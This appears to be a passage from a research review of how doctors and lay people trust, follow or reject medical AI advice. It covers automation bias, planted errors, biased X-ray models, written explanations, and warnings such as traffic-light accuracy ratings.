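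Lack and colleagues argue for this sequence but report no new experiment, and they acknowledge that a chain of thought does not necessarily increase deference. The measurements they cite come from other studies. Fewer than 1% of people who saw Google's AI summaries clicked through to a source. Even random citations raised readers' trust in an answer. In a study of clinicians, many failed to notice when explanations contradicted each other, and some who saw an explanation at odds with medical fact said "the model must know something I don't". Experiments with doctors have also linked explanations to following wrong advice, although experienced physicians resisted it better than lay people did.

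These findings make the account plausible, but they concern web summaries, citations and several kinds of explanation, so they do not establish that the human-like form of a chain of thought makes clinicians defer. Lay readers may be particularly prone to defer, because they cannot easily judge whether an argument is sound. Afolabi and colleagues had five doctors and ten lay people rate three models' answers to 30 health questions from an online forum. The doctors found clear differences in quality between the models, while the lay people rated them all about equally well.

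Lack and colleagues conclude that developers and teachers should actively discourage people from asking models for reasons. Zohny is more favourable to the practice, because human doctors also act on intuition and construct their reasons afterwards, and because patients and colleagues can at least contest stated reasons. In a blinded study with simulated patients, 89% to 93% of treatment recommendations from the medical AI system AMIE agreed with guidelines, compared with 75% to 81% for primary care physicians. Zohny accepts that AMIE's step-by-step account may be partly constructed after the fact, and suggests giving more weight to its guideline citations.

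A ban on reasons would also remove claims that a doctor can check. If the copilot writes only "treat for a urine infection", the man's doctor has a conclusion to accept or reject. If it adds that there were white cells in his urine, she can look at the test result and may find that the sample came from another patient.

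## Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Suppose a doctor and an AI model each diagnose the same 100 patients. The model is right about 80 of them. The doctor, working alone, is right about 70:

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | 60 | 20 |
| **Model wrong** | 10 | 10 |

If she always follows the model, she will be right 80 times, and if she never does, 70 times. The advice can help her only in the 20 cases where it would correct her, and can harm her only in the 10 where it would talk her out of a right answer. If a is the share of the 20 corrections she accepts and m is the share of the 10 harmful cases in which the model misleads her, the number she gets right is

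70 + 20a − 10m

A doctor who accepts half of the corrections and is misled in half of the harmful cases gets 70 + 10 − 5 = 75, less than the 80 she would get by always following the model. A doctor who could always tell good advice from bad would get 90, better than either the model or the doctor alone.

Trusting the model more does not help her tell right advice from wrong. If she follows it equally often whether it is right or wrong, her total of correct decisions stays between 70 and 80. To beat the model, she must accept a share of its corrections, a, greater than ½ + m/2, where m is the share of harmful cases in which she follows it. For example, if she follows it in two of the 10 harmful cases, she must accept more than 12 of the 20 corrections.

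Doctors may often fail to meet that demanding standard. An essay in the medical journal JAMA, reported by the trade publication Medical Economics, argues that where AI alone consistently outperforms people alone, it also outperforms people working with AI. The example is simpler than real practice because it treats all errors as equally harmful and assumes that the doctor and the model never reach an answer together that neither had alone.

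### Physicians given planted errors

Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested how doctors handle bad advice. In mid-2025 they gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes, along with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

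Three other physicians, who did not know which advice each participant had received, graded the answers. The average score was 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with the planted errors, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Because only half the recommendations in the second group contained errors, the difference on the cases with errors was probably about 28 points, if the sound recommendations helped both groups equally. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with the planted errors. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of each group chose to consult ChatGPT.

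The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot separate the harm of bad advice from the loss of good advice. A physician who spotted a planted error and ignored the advice still had to solve the case unaided, while physicians in the other group had a sound recommendation to use. The error rate was also high, at half the cases, and physicians who had found ChatGPT reliable before had little reason to expect it.

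The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues whose results are harder to explain by the loss of good advice. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The suggestions misled the inexperienced radiologists, unless they would have misjudged four out of five of the mammograms with wrong suggestions by themselves.

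Both experiments used test cases rather than the participants' own patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real care, looked for signs that physicians were copying a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the notes could also look alike if physicians had ignored the chatbot's good suggestions. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* has since tested a way to make physicians more careful.

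### Labels that outweighed the outcomes

Doctors often learn how their patients fared, which should eventually expose a faulty tool. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians in total. Each physician imagined using a drug still under development to treat 60 patients with a fictitious disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

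The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups. At the end, the physicians rated its effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100:

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| "High sensitivity" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
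| Rated effectiveness, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels and came away believing them. In the second experiment, they also believed in a drug that did nothing.

In the first experiment, the AI's labels looked accurate because the physicians followed them. They treated more of the "high sensitivity" patients, so about 65% of that group would have recovered, compared with 48% of the other group. A physician keeping a rough count of recoveries would have seen the pattern the AI had predicted. To discover that the labels were wrong, she had to compare only the patients she had treated, who recovered equally often in both groups.

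This cannot explain the second experiment, where 70% of patients recovered whether or not they took the drug. But at the average treatment rates, a physician would have seen about 16 "high sensitivity" patients recover after taking the drug and only eight "low sensitivity" patients. Physicians who gave more doses tended to rate the drug as more effective, which suggests they were counting successes without comparing them with recoveries among untreated patients.

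Following the labels may have been reasonable at first. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, nobody had told them whether the AI had been validated, and medical training encourages doctors to follow established classifications. Vinas and colleagues accept that these reasons could explain the treatment decisions, but argue that the effectiveness ratings should have reflected the recoveries. The participants were also online recruits who said they were doctors, and they had no patient histories to work from.

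The physicians may not have been deferring to AI in particular. In an earlier study, the same researchers found this pattern among members of the public without presenting the labels as an AI's work. The new experiments included no comparison with labels from a human expert.

### Good advice that goes unused

An early trial found the opposite problem, that physicians gained little from a language model that outperformed them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians up to six difficult cases in an hour. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and the rest had only those sources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

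Some of the physicians who seem to have wasted good advice may never have received it. When the researchers tested GPT-4 alone, they entered the cases themselves, using instructions they had refined over several attempts. The physicians wrote their own questions, and about half of those with access to GPT-4 had previously used such models less than once a month or not at all. A physician who leaves out an important finding may get worse advice than the model could have given.

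The trial took place in late 2023, and current models are far more capable. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later randomised trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on patient-care tasks. It also cites work suggesting larger benefits when physicians are trained in AI or when the model is part of a collaborative workflow.

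### One test result, two sources

To test whether doctors undervalue advice because it comes from AI, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, gave 372 Danish general practitioners (GPs) equally good advice from different sources. The GPs read about six patients with a possible urinary tract infection and estimated the probability of infection before and after seeing a test result. The result came from a dipstick, a strip that changes colour in urine, for some GPs and from an AI tool that analysed patient data for others.

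The researchers gave the two tests the same accuracy. Each caught 80% of infections and correctly cleared 60% of patients without one. A positive result should therefore multiply the odds of infection by 0.8/0.4 = 2, and a negative result should multiply them by 0.2/0.6 = 1/3. For a patient who starts at 50%, the average responses that Huang and colleagues estimated give these probabilities:

| Result | Correct probability | GPs after a dipstick | GPs after AI |
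|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 67% | 68% | 65% |
| Negative | 25% | 23% | 35% |

Overall, the GPs changed their estimates 41% less after an AI result than after a dipstick result. About a third of those with the AI tool barely changed their estimates for most patients, compared with 7% of those with the dipstick. The other GPs responded to a positive AI result as strongly as to a positive dipstick result, but gave too little weight to a negative AI result.

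GPs were 15 percentage points less likely to drop a planned antibiotic when the negative result that should have persuaded them came from the AI, so rejecting right advice can lead to a patient getting an unnecessary drug.

Yet GPs in the same study relied too much on test results. In a later part, some of them saw an AI result together with a dipstick result that the AI had already taken into account. The researchers told them that the dipstick added no information, but they changed their estimates almost as much as when the two results were independent. If the estimate for a patient starts at 50%, one positive result of this strength should raise it to 67%, but counting the result twice raises it to 80%.

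### Where conversations with the public broke down

Patients who consult a language model on their own have to decide what to tell it. Bean, Payne and colleagues studied this with 1,298 UK adults in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). The participants imagined having the symptoms in one of ten scenarios written by doctors. They then chose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they thought relevant. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or any source they would normally use at home.

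When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as these people did and named relevant conditions more often.

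Some of the models' knowledge never appeared in their answers. They mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the person's opening message gave only part of the necessary information, though seven of those people added more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. When two people described very similar symptoms of a bleed around the brain, one was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

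Participants also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.3 conditions, of which 39% were correct, so they picked out the right suggestions only slightly better than they would have by choosing at random.

Bean and colleagues collected these data in 2024, and newer models may be better at asking for missing symptoms. But higher scores on medical exams would not establish that, because the exam scores of the models in the study did not predict how well people did with them. Simulated patients played by a language model were also a poor guide to how well people did, since they named a relevant condition in about 61% of cases.

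### How trust changes with experience

Interviews with clinicians suggest that explanations matter most when a tool is new. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed 14 doctors and nurses from Australian intensive care units for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), and showed them alerts from a model that predicts patient deterioration. The clinicians wanted explanations for complex or unfamiliar cases, and thought that junior staff would need them most. They expected that, as they gained experience with a tool, they would judge it mainly by whether its alerts proved right. They did not much mind if two methods explained the same alert differently, as long as the alert was accurate.

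None of the 14 participants reported having used AI-based decision support, so they were predicting how their trust would develop. All the alerts they saw were correct. They might have cared more about conflicting explanations if they had needed them to spot a false alert.

In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic who were trying out a model that suggests which of four treatments a patient needs. The psychologists first worked out what the model's output meant, then considered the risks, and finally decided when they would rely on it. Charts of the model's uncertainty, and of the evidence for and against each prediction, helped them decide. They were willing to rely on the model for low-risk tasks, such as screening before an interview. To keep trusting it, they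 wanted regular data on its performance.

Kelly and colleagues distinguish intrinsic trust, which comes from seeing that a model's reasoning makes sense, from extrinsic trust, which comes from its past performance. A new tool has no local record, so clinicians have to depend more on its reasoning. However, reasoning that matches a clinician's expectations may also contain her mistakes.

Clinicians' trust in a tool can fall sharply after they see it make a mistake, even when its overall performance is no worse than expected. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) found reports of this in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, their review of 140 studies. A tool that is right 80% of the time has a 67% chance of making at least one mistake in its first five cases (1 − 0.8⁵), so a doctor who gives up on it after the first mistake will probably do so within those five cases.

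One ordinary mistake should only slightly lower a clinician's opinion of an AI tool. Suppose she thinks the tool is equally likely to be 80% or 60% accurate, so she expects it to be right 70% of the time. A tool that is 60% accurate makes mistakes twice as often as one that is 80% accurate, so one mistake raises the probability that she has the worse tool from 1/2 to 2/3. Her expected accuracy should then fall from 70% to about 67%. A bizarre mistake could justify a larger change, because it may mean that the tool cannot handle a whole class of patients.

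Repeated false alarms are better grounds for losing trust. The Australian clinicians warned that too many would make staff stop responding. Most of the patients that Epic's sepsis model flagged in tests did not have sepsis, so a nurse who became sceptical of its alerts would have understood them correctly.

### Stated trust and actual reliance

Most studies of trust do not establish whether clinicians act on that trust. Of the 140 studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, 57 measured trust, some by more than one method. Forty-one of these used questionnaires or other self-reports, and 17 observed behaviour, such as how often clinicians overrode the AI. Only six measured whether people's trust matched the AI's performance.

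People's stated opinion of a tool may not predict how closely they follow it. In the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues, the physicians gave the AI an average reliability rating of 3.65 out of 5. Those who rated it as less reliable followed its labels about as closely as the others, so a hospital could not have used these ratings to identify the physicians most at risk of being misled.

Observing how often people follow advice does not show whether it improved their decisions. In the 100-patient example, suppose the doctor switches to the model's answer in 15 of the 30 cases where exactly one of the two is right. If all 15 switches correct her mistakes, she ends up with 85 right answers. If only five do and the other 10 replace right answers with wrong ones, she ends up with 65. She follows the model equally often either way, so the difference is visible only if somebody checks the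 diagnoses. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue that common measures such as trust, reliance and acceptance often fail to capture when AI is useful to clinicians.

### Opacity and other reasons for distrust

Some clinicians distrust AI because they cannot see how it works. In the Danish dipstick experiment, GPs who mentioned a lack of transparency were less likely to use the AI result, while those who mentioned its accuracy or its additional data were more likely to. The GPs were explaining their own decisions, so their comments do not prove that opacity was the cause. The GPs who ignored the AI also tended to work in clinics that used email and video consultations less, which suggests a more general reluctance to use new technology.

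The comparison with the dipstick does not isolate the effect of opacity either. The AI tool was harder to inspect, but it was also new and was software rather than a physical test. GPs can use a dipstick without understanding its chemistry because medical training teaches them that a negative result is good evidence against infection. They applied that rule to the dipstick but not to an AI result of equal accuracy, a difference Huang and colleagues attribute to training. If opacity alone had made GPs discount the AI, they should also have discounted its positive results, but those who used the tool gave its positive results full weight.

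Physicians in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues also followed the AI's meaningless labels, even though they were told nothing about how it classified patients. They had no other information about the patients, whereas the Danish GPs had descriptions of symptoms and years of experience with the disease. How much doctors rely on an opaque tool may therefore depend on what other information and experience they have.

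On a busy ward, workload and poor design can make clinicians rely less on a model, whether or not it is opaque. Strong and colleagues cite studies in which frequent false alarms or a badly integrated interface added to clinicians' work. A nurse who has no time to open a sepsis alert will not read its explanation.

Researchers can isolate the effect of opacity by giving all participants the same advice but explaining it to only some of them. In an experiment with 257 medical students, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that participants treated AI advice with explanations as 15.2 percentage points more accurate than it was. A doctor who overestimated the model that much would accept more of its mistakes as well as more of its corrections.

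## Experiments on whether explanations and warnings improve decisions

The extra trust that explanations create would be justified if explanations also helped people tell right advice from wrong. In the 100-patient example, a useful explanation would lead the doctor to accept more of the 20 corrections without following the model in more of the 10 harmful cases. Researchers have tested whether heat maps, named features, similar cases and written reasons help in this way. They have also tested warnings, which mark a recommendation as doubtful without explaining how the model reached it.

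### Heat maps and a biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They assessed two cases without AI, to establish a baseline, and six with a model's predictions. For those six, about half the clinicians also saw heat maps.

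For three of those six cases, the predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately trained to be biased. One of them rated pneumonia as likely if the patient was 80 or older, according to Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The clinicians' baseline accuracy was 73.0%, and it changed by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Predictions | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
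|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered only about two percentage points of the accuracy lost to the biased models, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The experiment therefore found no clear benefit, but it doesn't rule one out, since the top of that interval is nearly two-thirds of the loss.

For patients over 80, the maps highlighted signs such as low bone density, which is common in old age and irrelevant to pneumonia. To detect the bias from this, a clinician had to notice that the map was marking bone rather than lung, and then infer that the model was reacting to age. The graduate students who spotted the snow behind the wolves in the LIME experiment had an easier task, partly because they saw more predictions from the faulty classifier than these clinicians saw from the biased models.

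Malcom and Smith note that the US Food and Drug Administration had asked developers to make the logic of AI models transparent or explainable so that clinicians could review it. The experiment suggests that clinicians need more than access to an explanation. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand the explanation and what it conveys.

### Explanations in a dermatologist's own terms

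A heat map shows where in an image a model found something but not what it found. The system described in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2023) shows both. It looks for features that dermatologists already use, such as black dots at the edge of a mole, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. Its diagnosis is therefore based on the features it lists, although nobody can follow how its neural network detects them.

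In one study, 116 clinicians diagnosed images of moles and melanomas in three phases: alone, then with an AI system's diagnosis, then with the diagnosis and its explanation. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the percentage of melanomas and the percentage of harmless moles they diagnosed correctly, was 66.2% alone, 72.3% with the diagnosis, and 73.2% with the explanation added. The difference between the last two figures could easily be due to chance. Yet the explanations raised the clinicians' trust in the system's diagnoses by 17.5% and their confidence in their own by 12.3%.

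The clinicians may also have become more willing to accept the system's mistakes. They agreed with 63% of its wrong diagnoses before they saw explanations and 67.9% afterwards, though this increase too could be due to chance. Clinicians who regularly took part in scientific discussions of skin imaging gained the most from the explanations, while those who rarely used skin imaging did worse with explanations than with the system's diagnosis alone.

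A follow-up with an improved model found a small gain in accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2024) asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 images. Explanations raised their balanced accuracy from 79.9% to 82.7%, or by roughly half an image each. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same, and this time experience made no difference to the benefit. In both studies, participants saw the explanations last, on images they had already diagnosed, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look.

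Reviews have not settled whether explanations reliably raise clinicians' trust, partly because researchers define trust differently. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 studies, of which only 15 defined trust explicitly, and no two of those used the same definition. In one study, obstetric staff named explainability among their reasons for trusting AI, along with validation and good personal experience. Another found that explainability did not improve biochemistry staff's trust in decision support.

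Even a consistent rise in trust would be weak evidence of a change in behaviour. Barbu and colleagues cite a study of 223 dermatologists in which self-reported trust accounted for at most 24% of the variation in how much they relied on AI.

### Written reasons for lay people

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in Nature Medicine in August 2026) compared four ways of presenting a model's diagnosis. Some participants saw only the diagnosis and the model's confidence in it. Others saw a heat map, a set of similar images with the same diagnosis, or written reasons from GPT-4V, an older language model that can process images.

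The 623 lay people in the first experiment read a short guide to melanoma and then judged whether each of 12 moles was cancerous. The researchers chose the images so that the AI was right about ten and wrong about two. With its help, average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%, mostly because people recognised more of the harmless moles. The changes in percentage points were:

| Shown to the participant | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
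|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written reasons made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. This gave the best overall result because the AI was right five times out of six, but there is no sign that written reasons helped anyone recognise its mistakes. People who received them were also worse at judging their own accuracy when the AI was wrong.

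The quality of the reasons seems to have mattered little to lay readers. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness. Among the explanations they rated poorly, written reasons for a correct diagnosis still improved people's accuracy by 11.7 points more than heat maps did.

The reasons were probably more persuasive because of how the researchers produced them. A separate image classifier made each diagnosis. The researchers then gave GPT-4V the image and the diagnosis and asked it to explain the diagnosis briefly, listing only the criteria it was certain of. GPT-4V could not see how the classifier worked or reject its diagnosis, so it justified each diagnosis whether or not the classifier was right. In one case the classifier mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V listed the mole's mismatched halves among its reasons. A lay person could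 see the mismatch in the picture without knowing that harmless moles can be asymmetrical too.

### Were the physicians resistant?

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians did a much harder task. They saw 12 photographs of skin conditions, with no patient history, and typed their three most likely diagnoses. Most of the photographs showed eczema, Lyme disease, a skin lymphoma or pityriasis rosea, a rash that usually clears up by itself. Without AI, the physicians' first choice was right 11.5% of the time. The AI was right in about 79% of cases, and its help raised the physicians' accuracy by 21.5 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed, whichever explanation they saw.

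Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected the physicians. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes Xu as saying that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, while lay people use the same explanation to form an opinion.

The accuracy figures are weak evidence for this because the physicians' accuracy was already too low to fall much. Each physician saw two or three wrong predictions. If physicians would have diagnosed 11.5% of those cases correctly unaided, the AI could have turned only about 0.3 right answers per physician into wrong ones, compared with 1.4 per lay person. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's would also have shown no loss of accuracy, even though she had followed bad advice. Researchers would have to count how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong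 answer to detect this.

The physicians also often failed to make the AI's correct diagnosis their first choice. If their accuracy stayed at 11.5% on the fifth of cases that the AI got wrong, their overall accuracy of 33% implies that their first choice was right in only about 38% of the cases that the AI got right. Some of their apparent resistance to wrong advice may therefore have been reluctance to follow any advice. However, the share of cases with the right diagnosis somewhere among their three choices rose from 16.1% to 59.6%, so many of them probably listed the AI's diagnosis second or third.

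The researchers gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students to separate the effect of expertise from that of task difficulty. The students followed the AI more than the physicians did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. This comparison is better evidence for the researchers' conclusion because both groups faced the same kind of cases.

However, the formal comparison used a measure that does not separate deference from lack of skill. It classed people as deferential if they were right only in cases where the AI was right, which could easily describe a physician who ignored the AI. With an 11.5% chance of success on each of two or three cases, between 69% and 78% of physicians would get all of them wrong on their own. The share of people classed as deferential was 6.7 percentage points higher among the students (confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0), but some of that gap may only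 reflect students' weaker knowledge of dermatology.

The same problem affects the finding that deferential people had the lowest accuracy before they saw the AI's answer. Less skilled people are less likely to answer correctly when the AI is wrong, whether or not they defer to it, so part of the link between deference and low initial accuracy comes from how deference is defined.

Zewe reports that the physicians did best with the diagnosis alone. Their accuracy rose by 8.1 points less with written reasons, but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. Written reasons clearly made the physicians' confidence a better guide to whether they were right than it was without AI. The correlation between the two was almost zero (0.08) without AI and 0.49 with written reasons. A doctor who knows when she is likely to be wrong can refer the patient to a dermatologist.

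### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

Written reasoning had more favourable results in an experiment with specialists. For *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues recruited 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience. Each radiologist read a short description and at least one scan for each of 20 published cases, then typed in a diagnosis. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a plain answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

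| Output | Accuracy compared with no AI | Advice that was right | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | +5.0 points | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | +2.5 points | 65% for the first diagnosis | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges cover cases where GPT-4's explanation was itself correct or incorrect. Only the radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning clearly did better than those without AI. They also did 7.2 points better than those shown the plain answer, though the confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 14.2.

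Part of that advantage came from better advice. GPT-4 got 16 of 20 diagnoses right when asked to explain step by step, compared with 15 for the plain prompt. The extra correct diagnosis could account for up to five of the 7.2 points.

Spitzer and colleagues say step-by-step reasoning helped because radiologists used it to spot GPT-4's errors. The last column of the table gives little support for this, because radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the reasoning as with the plain answer. The reasoning helped them spot errors only in comparison with the list.

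The researchers tried to separate the effect of the reasoning from the effect of better advice. When they adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step group still did better than the plain-answer group. They also separately analyzed the cases where the three outputs were equally right or equally wrong, of which there were eight, judging by the reported percentages. On these, radiologists were right 77.6% of the time without AI, 89.6% with the plain answer, 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 95.8% with the list. The reasoning had no significant effect, but most of these cases were probably easy, which left little room for an explanation to help.

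The list of five diagnoses did the most harm when it was wrong. In one case, a 59-year-old woman with a painful, long-blind eye and masses in her liver had an eye melanoma that had spread. The list put metastatic carcinoma first and left out melanoma, which the plain answer and the step-by-step output both raised as a possibility. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so a doctor may choose from it without considering anything else.

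In that case, the "step-by-step" text gave the diagnosis first and then the findings in its favour, so it was closer to a rationale than to a record of how GPT-4 had reached the answer. The radiologists could still compare the findings with the scan and, unlike the lay people judging moles, had the training to decide whether those findings supported the diagnosis.

### Accuracy ratings and traffic lights

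Even a good explanation gives a doctor more to read about every patient, but a warning could direct her attention to the few recommendations that most need checking. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports Qazi and colleagues' trial of this idea with 72 physicians who had training in AI. The physicians assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. As in their earlier trial, the researchers planted serious errors in three of the recommendations.

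One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical tests and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a red, orange or green light. The rating was the average of three language models' confidence ratings for the recommendation. Under the plan in the trial's registry entry, the light would be red if this average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange otherwise.

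The physicians with the ratings and lights scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If all of the gain came from the three cases with errors, it was about 15 points on those cases. Over all six cases, the gain was about half the size of the 14-point drop that planted errors caused in the earlier trial, but the comparison is rough because the trials used different physicians and different versions of ChatGPT.

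Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in gave credit for an accurate diagnosis and also for plausible alternatives, evidence for and against them, and sensible next steps. A physician could therefore score higher by reasoning more thoroughly while giving the same final diagnosis. More thorough reasoning is useful, but because the score includes it, the 7.6-point difference is hard to compare with the changes in accuracy in the other experiments.

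The trial also can't show which cue worked, because the physicians saw the general accuracy figure and the case-by-case traffic light together. A confidence figure alone may not be enough to adjust trust. Chanda and colleagues' 2023 melanoma study displayed the system's certainty along with its explanations, and clinicians' average trust was 6.95 when the system was confident and 6.96 when it was not. Unlike that display, the traffic light used colour, drew on other models, and compared the rating with ChatGPT's normal performance.

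A hospital would have to test whether the lights catch errors that occur naturally. The researchers deliberately put the mistakes into the recommendations, which may have made them easy for other models to detect. Language models train on similar text and may have learned the same false information about a disease. All three would then agree with the error, just as the groups of chest X-ray networks sometimes agreed on a wrong answer. A green light would make matters worse by encouraging the doctor to be less careful.

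The physicians scored higher even though the lights did not show how ChatGPT had reached its advice or which part of it was doubtful. This suggests that a warning can improve the use of an opaque model without making the model less opaque.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

A simpler way to make doctors think is to ask for their diagnosis before showing them the model's. Xu and colleagues tested this in both of their experiments. Some participants diagnosed each image before seeing the AI's answer. Others saw the AI's answer first, gave a diagnosis, and then reconsidered it with the AI's answer hidden.

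Seeing the AI's answer first made no detectable difference to the accuracy of people's final answers. The difference in accuracy between those who saw it first and the others was 0.5 points among lay participants and 2.0 points among physicians. The physicians' confidence interval spanned about 14 points, so the experiment could have missed an important effect.

Seeing the AI's answer first raised the share of people classed as deferential in most groups. For lay people the average increase was 8.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The largest increase for physicians was 19 points, among those who saw written reasons. The 153 physicians were split across eight combinations of order and explanation, with about 19 in each, so 19 points is about four people. The measure can also class people as deferential when they only lack skill.

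Accounts of this result differ in how strongly they state it. The abstract of the 2025 version states that seeing the AI first led to worse outcomes in both groups when the AI was wrong. The published abstract, in Stanford University's *All Publications*, says only that it "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", meaning that people stay too close to the first answer they see. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* is less cautious, concluding that physicians' ability to catch AI errors depends on thinking for themselves first. The published abstract's more cautious wording fits the data better.

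Asking for the doctor's diagnosis first may still help, because she will notice when the AI disagrees with her. The 2024 melanoma study tracked dermatologists' eye movements. Their eyes paused an average of 14.2 times per image when their diagnosis matched the system's and 19.6 times when it did not. With explanations on the screen, the figures were 16.7 and 22.7. Difficult images could explain some of the difference, because they cause more disagreement and also take longer to examine.

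Disagreement between the doctor and the AI could also trigger a further check. Xu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, showing more evidence when the doctor's first diagnosis differs from the AI's, or asking another person for an opinion when the AI has substantially changed her assessment. These checks would not need a second language model. However, the doctor would have to record her own diagnosis every time, whereas a traffic light adds work mainly when it turns red.

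### Why the results differ

Expertise explains some of the disagreement if it means skill at the particular task rather than a medical qualification. The lay people were right 69.7% of the time when choosing between two answers, while the primary care physicians were right 11.5% of the time when choosing from hundreds of skin diseases. Neither result shows how doctors behave on tasks they know well. Jabbour's clinicians had a more familiar task, diagnosing common causes of respiratory failure in hospital patients, but biased predictions still lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Expertise evidently offers some protection, but the way a system presents its advice can undo it. The radiologists rejected most wrong advice when GPT-4 gave one diagnosis but accepted most of it when GPT-4 gave a list.

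Some of the findings conflict only because the researchers measured different things. In the 2023 melanoma study, the explanations were a success if judged by trust but a near-failure if judged by diagnoses. The primary care physicians gained 21.5 points if only the first diagnosis counts and 43.5 if any of the three does. The broader measure makes sense if the doctor will order tests for all three conditions, but the narrower one matters more if she is about to start treatment.

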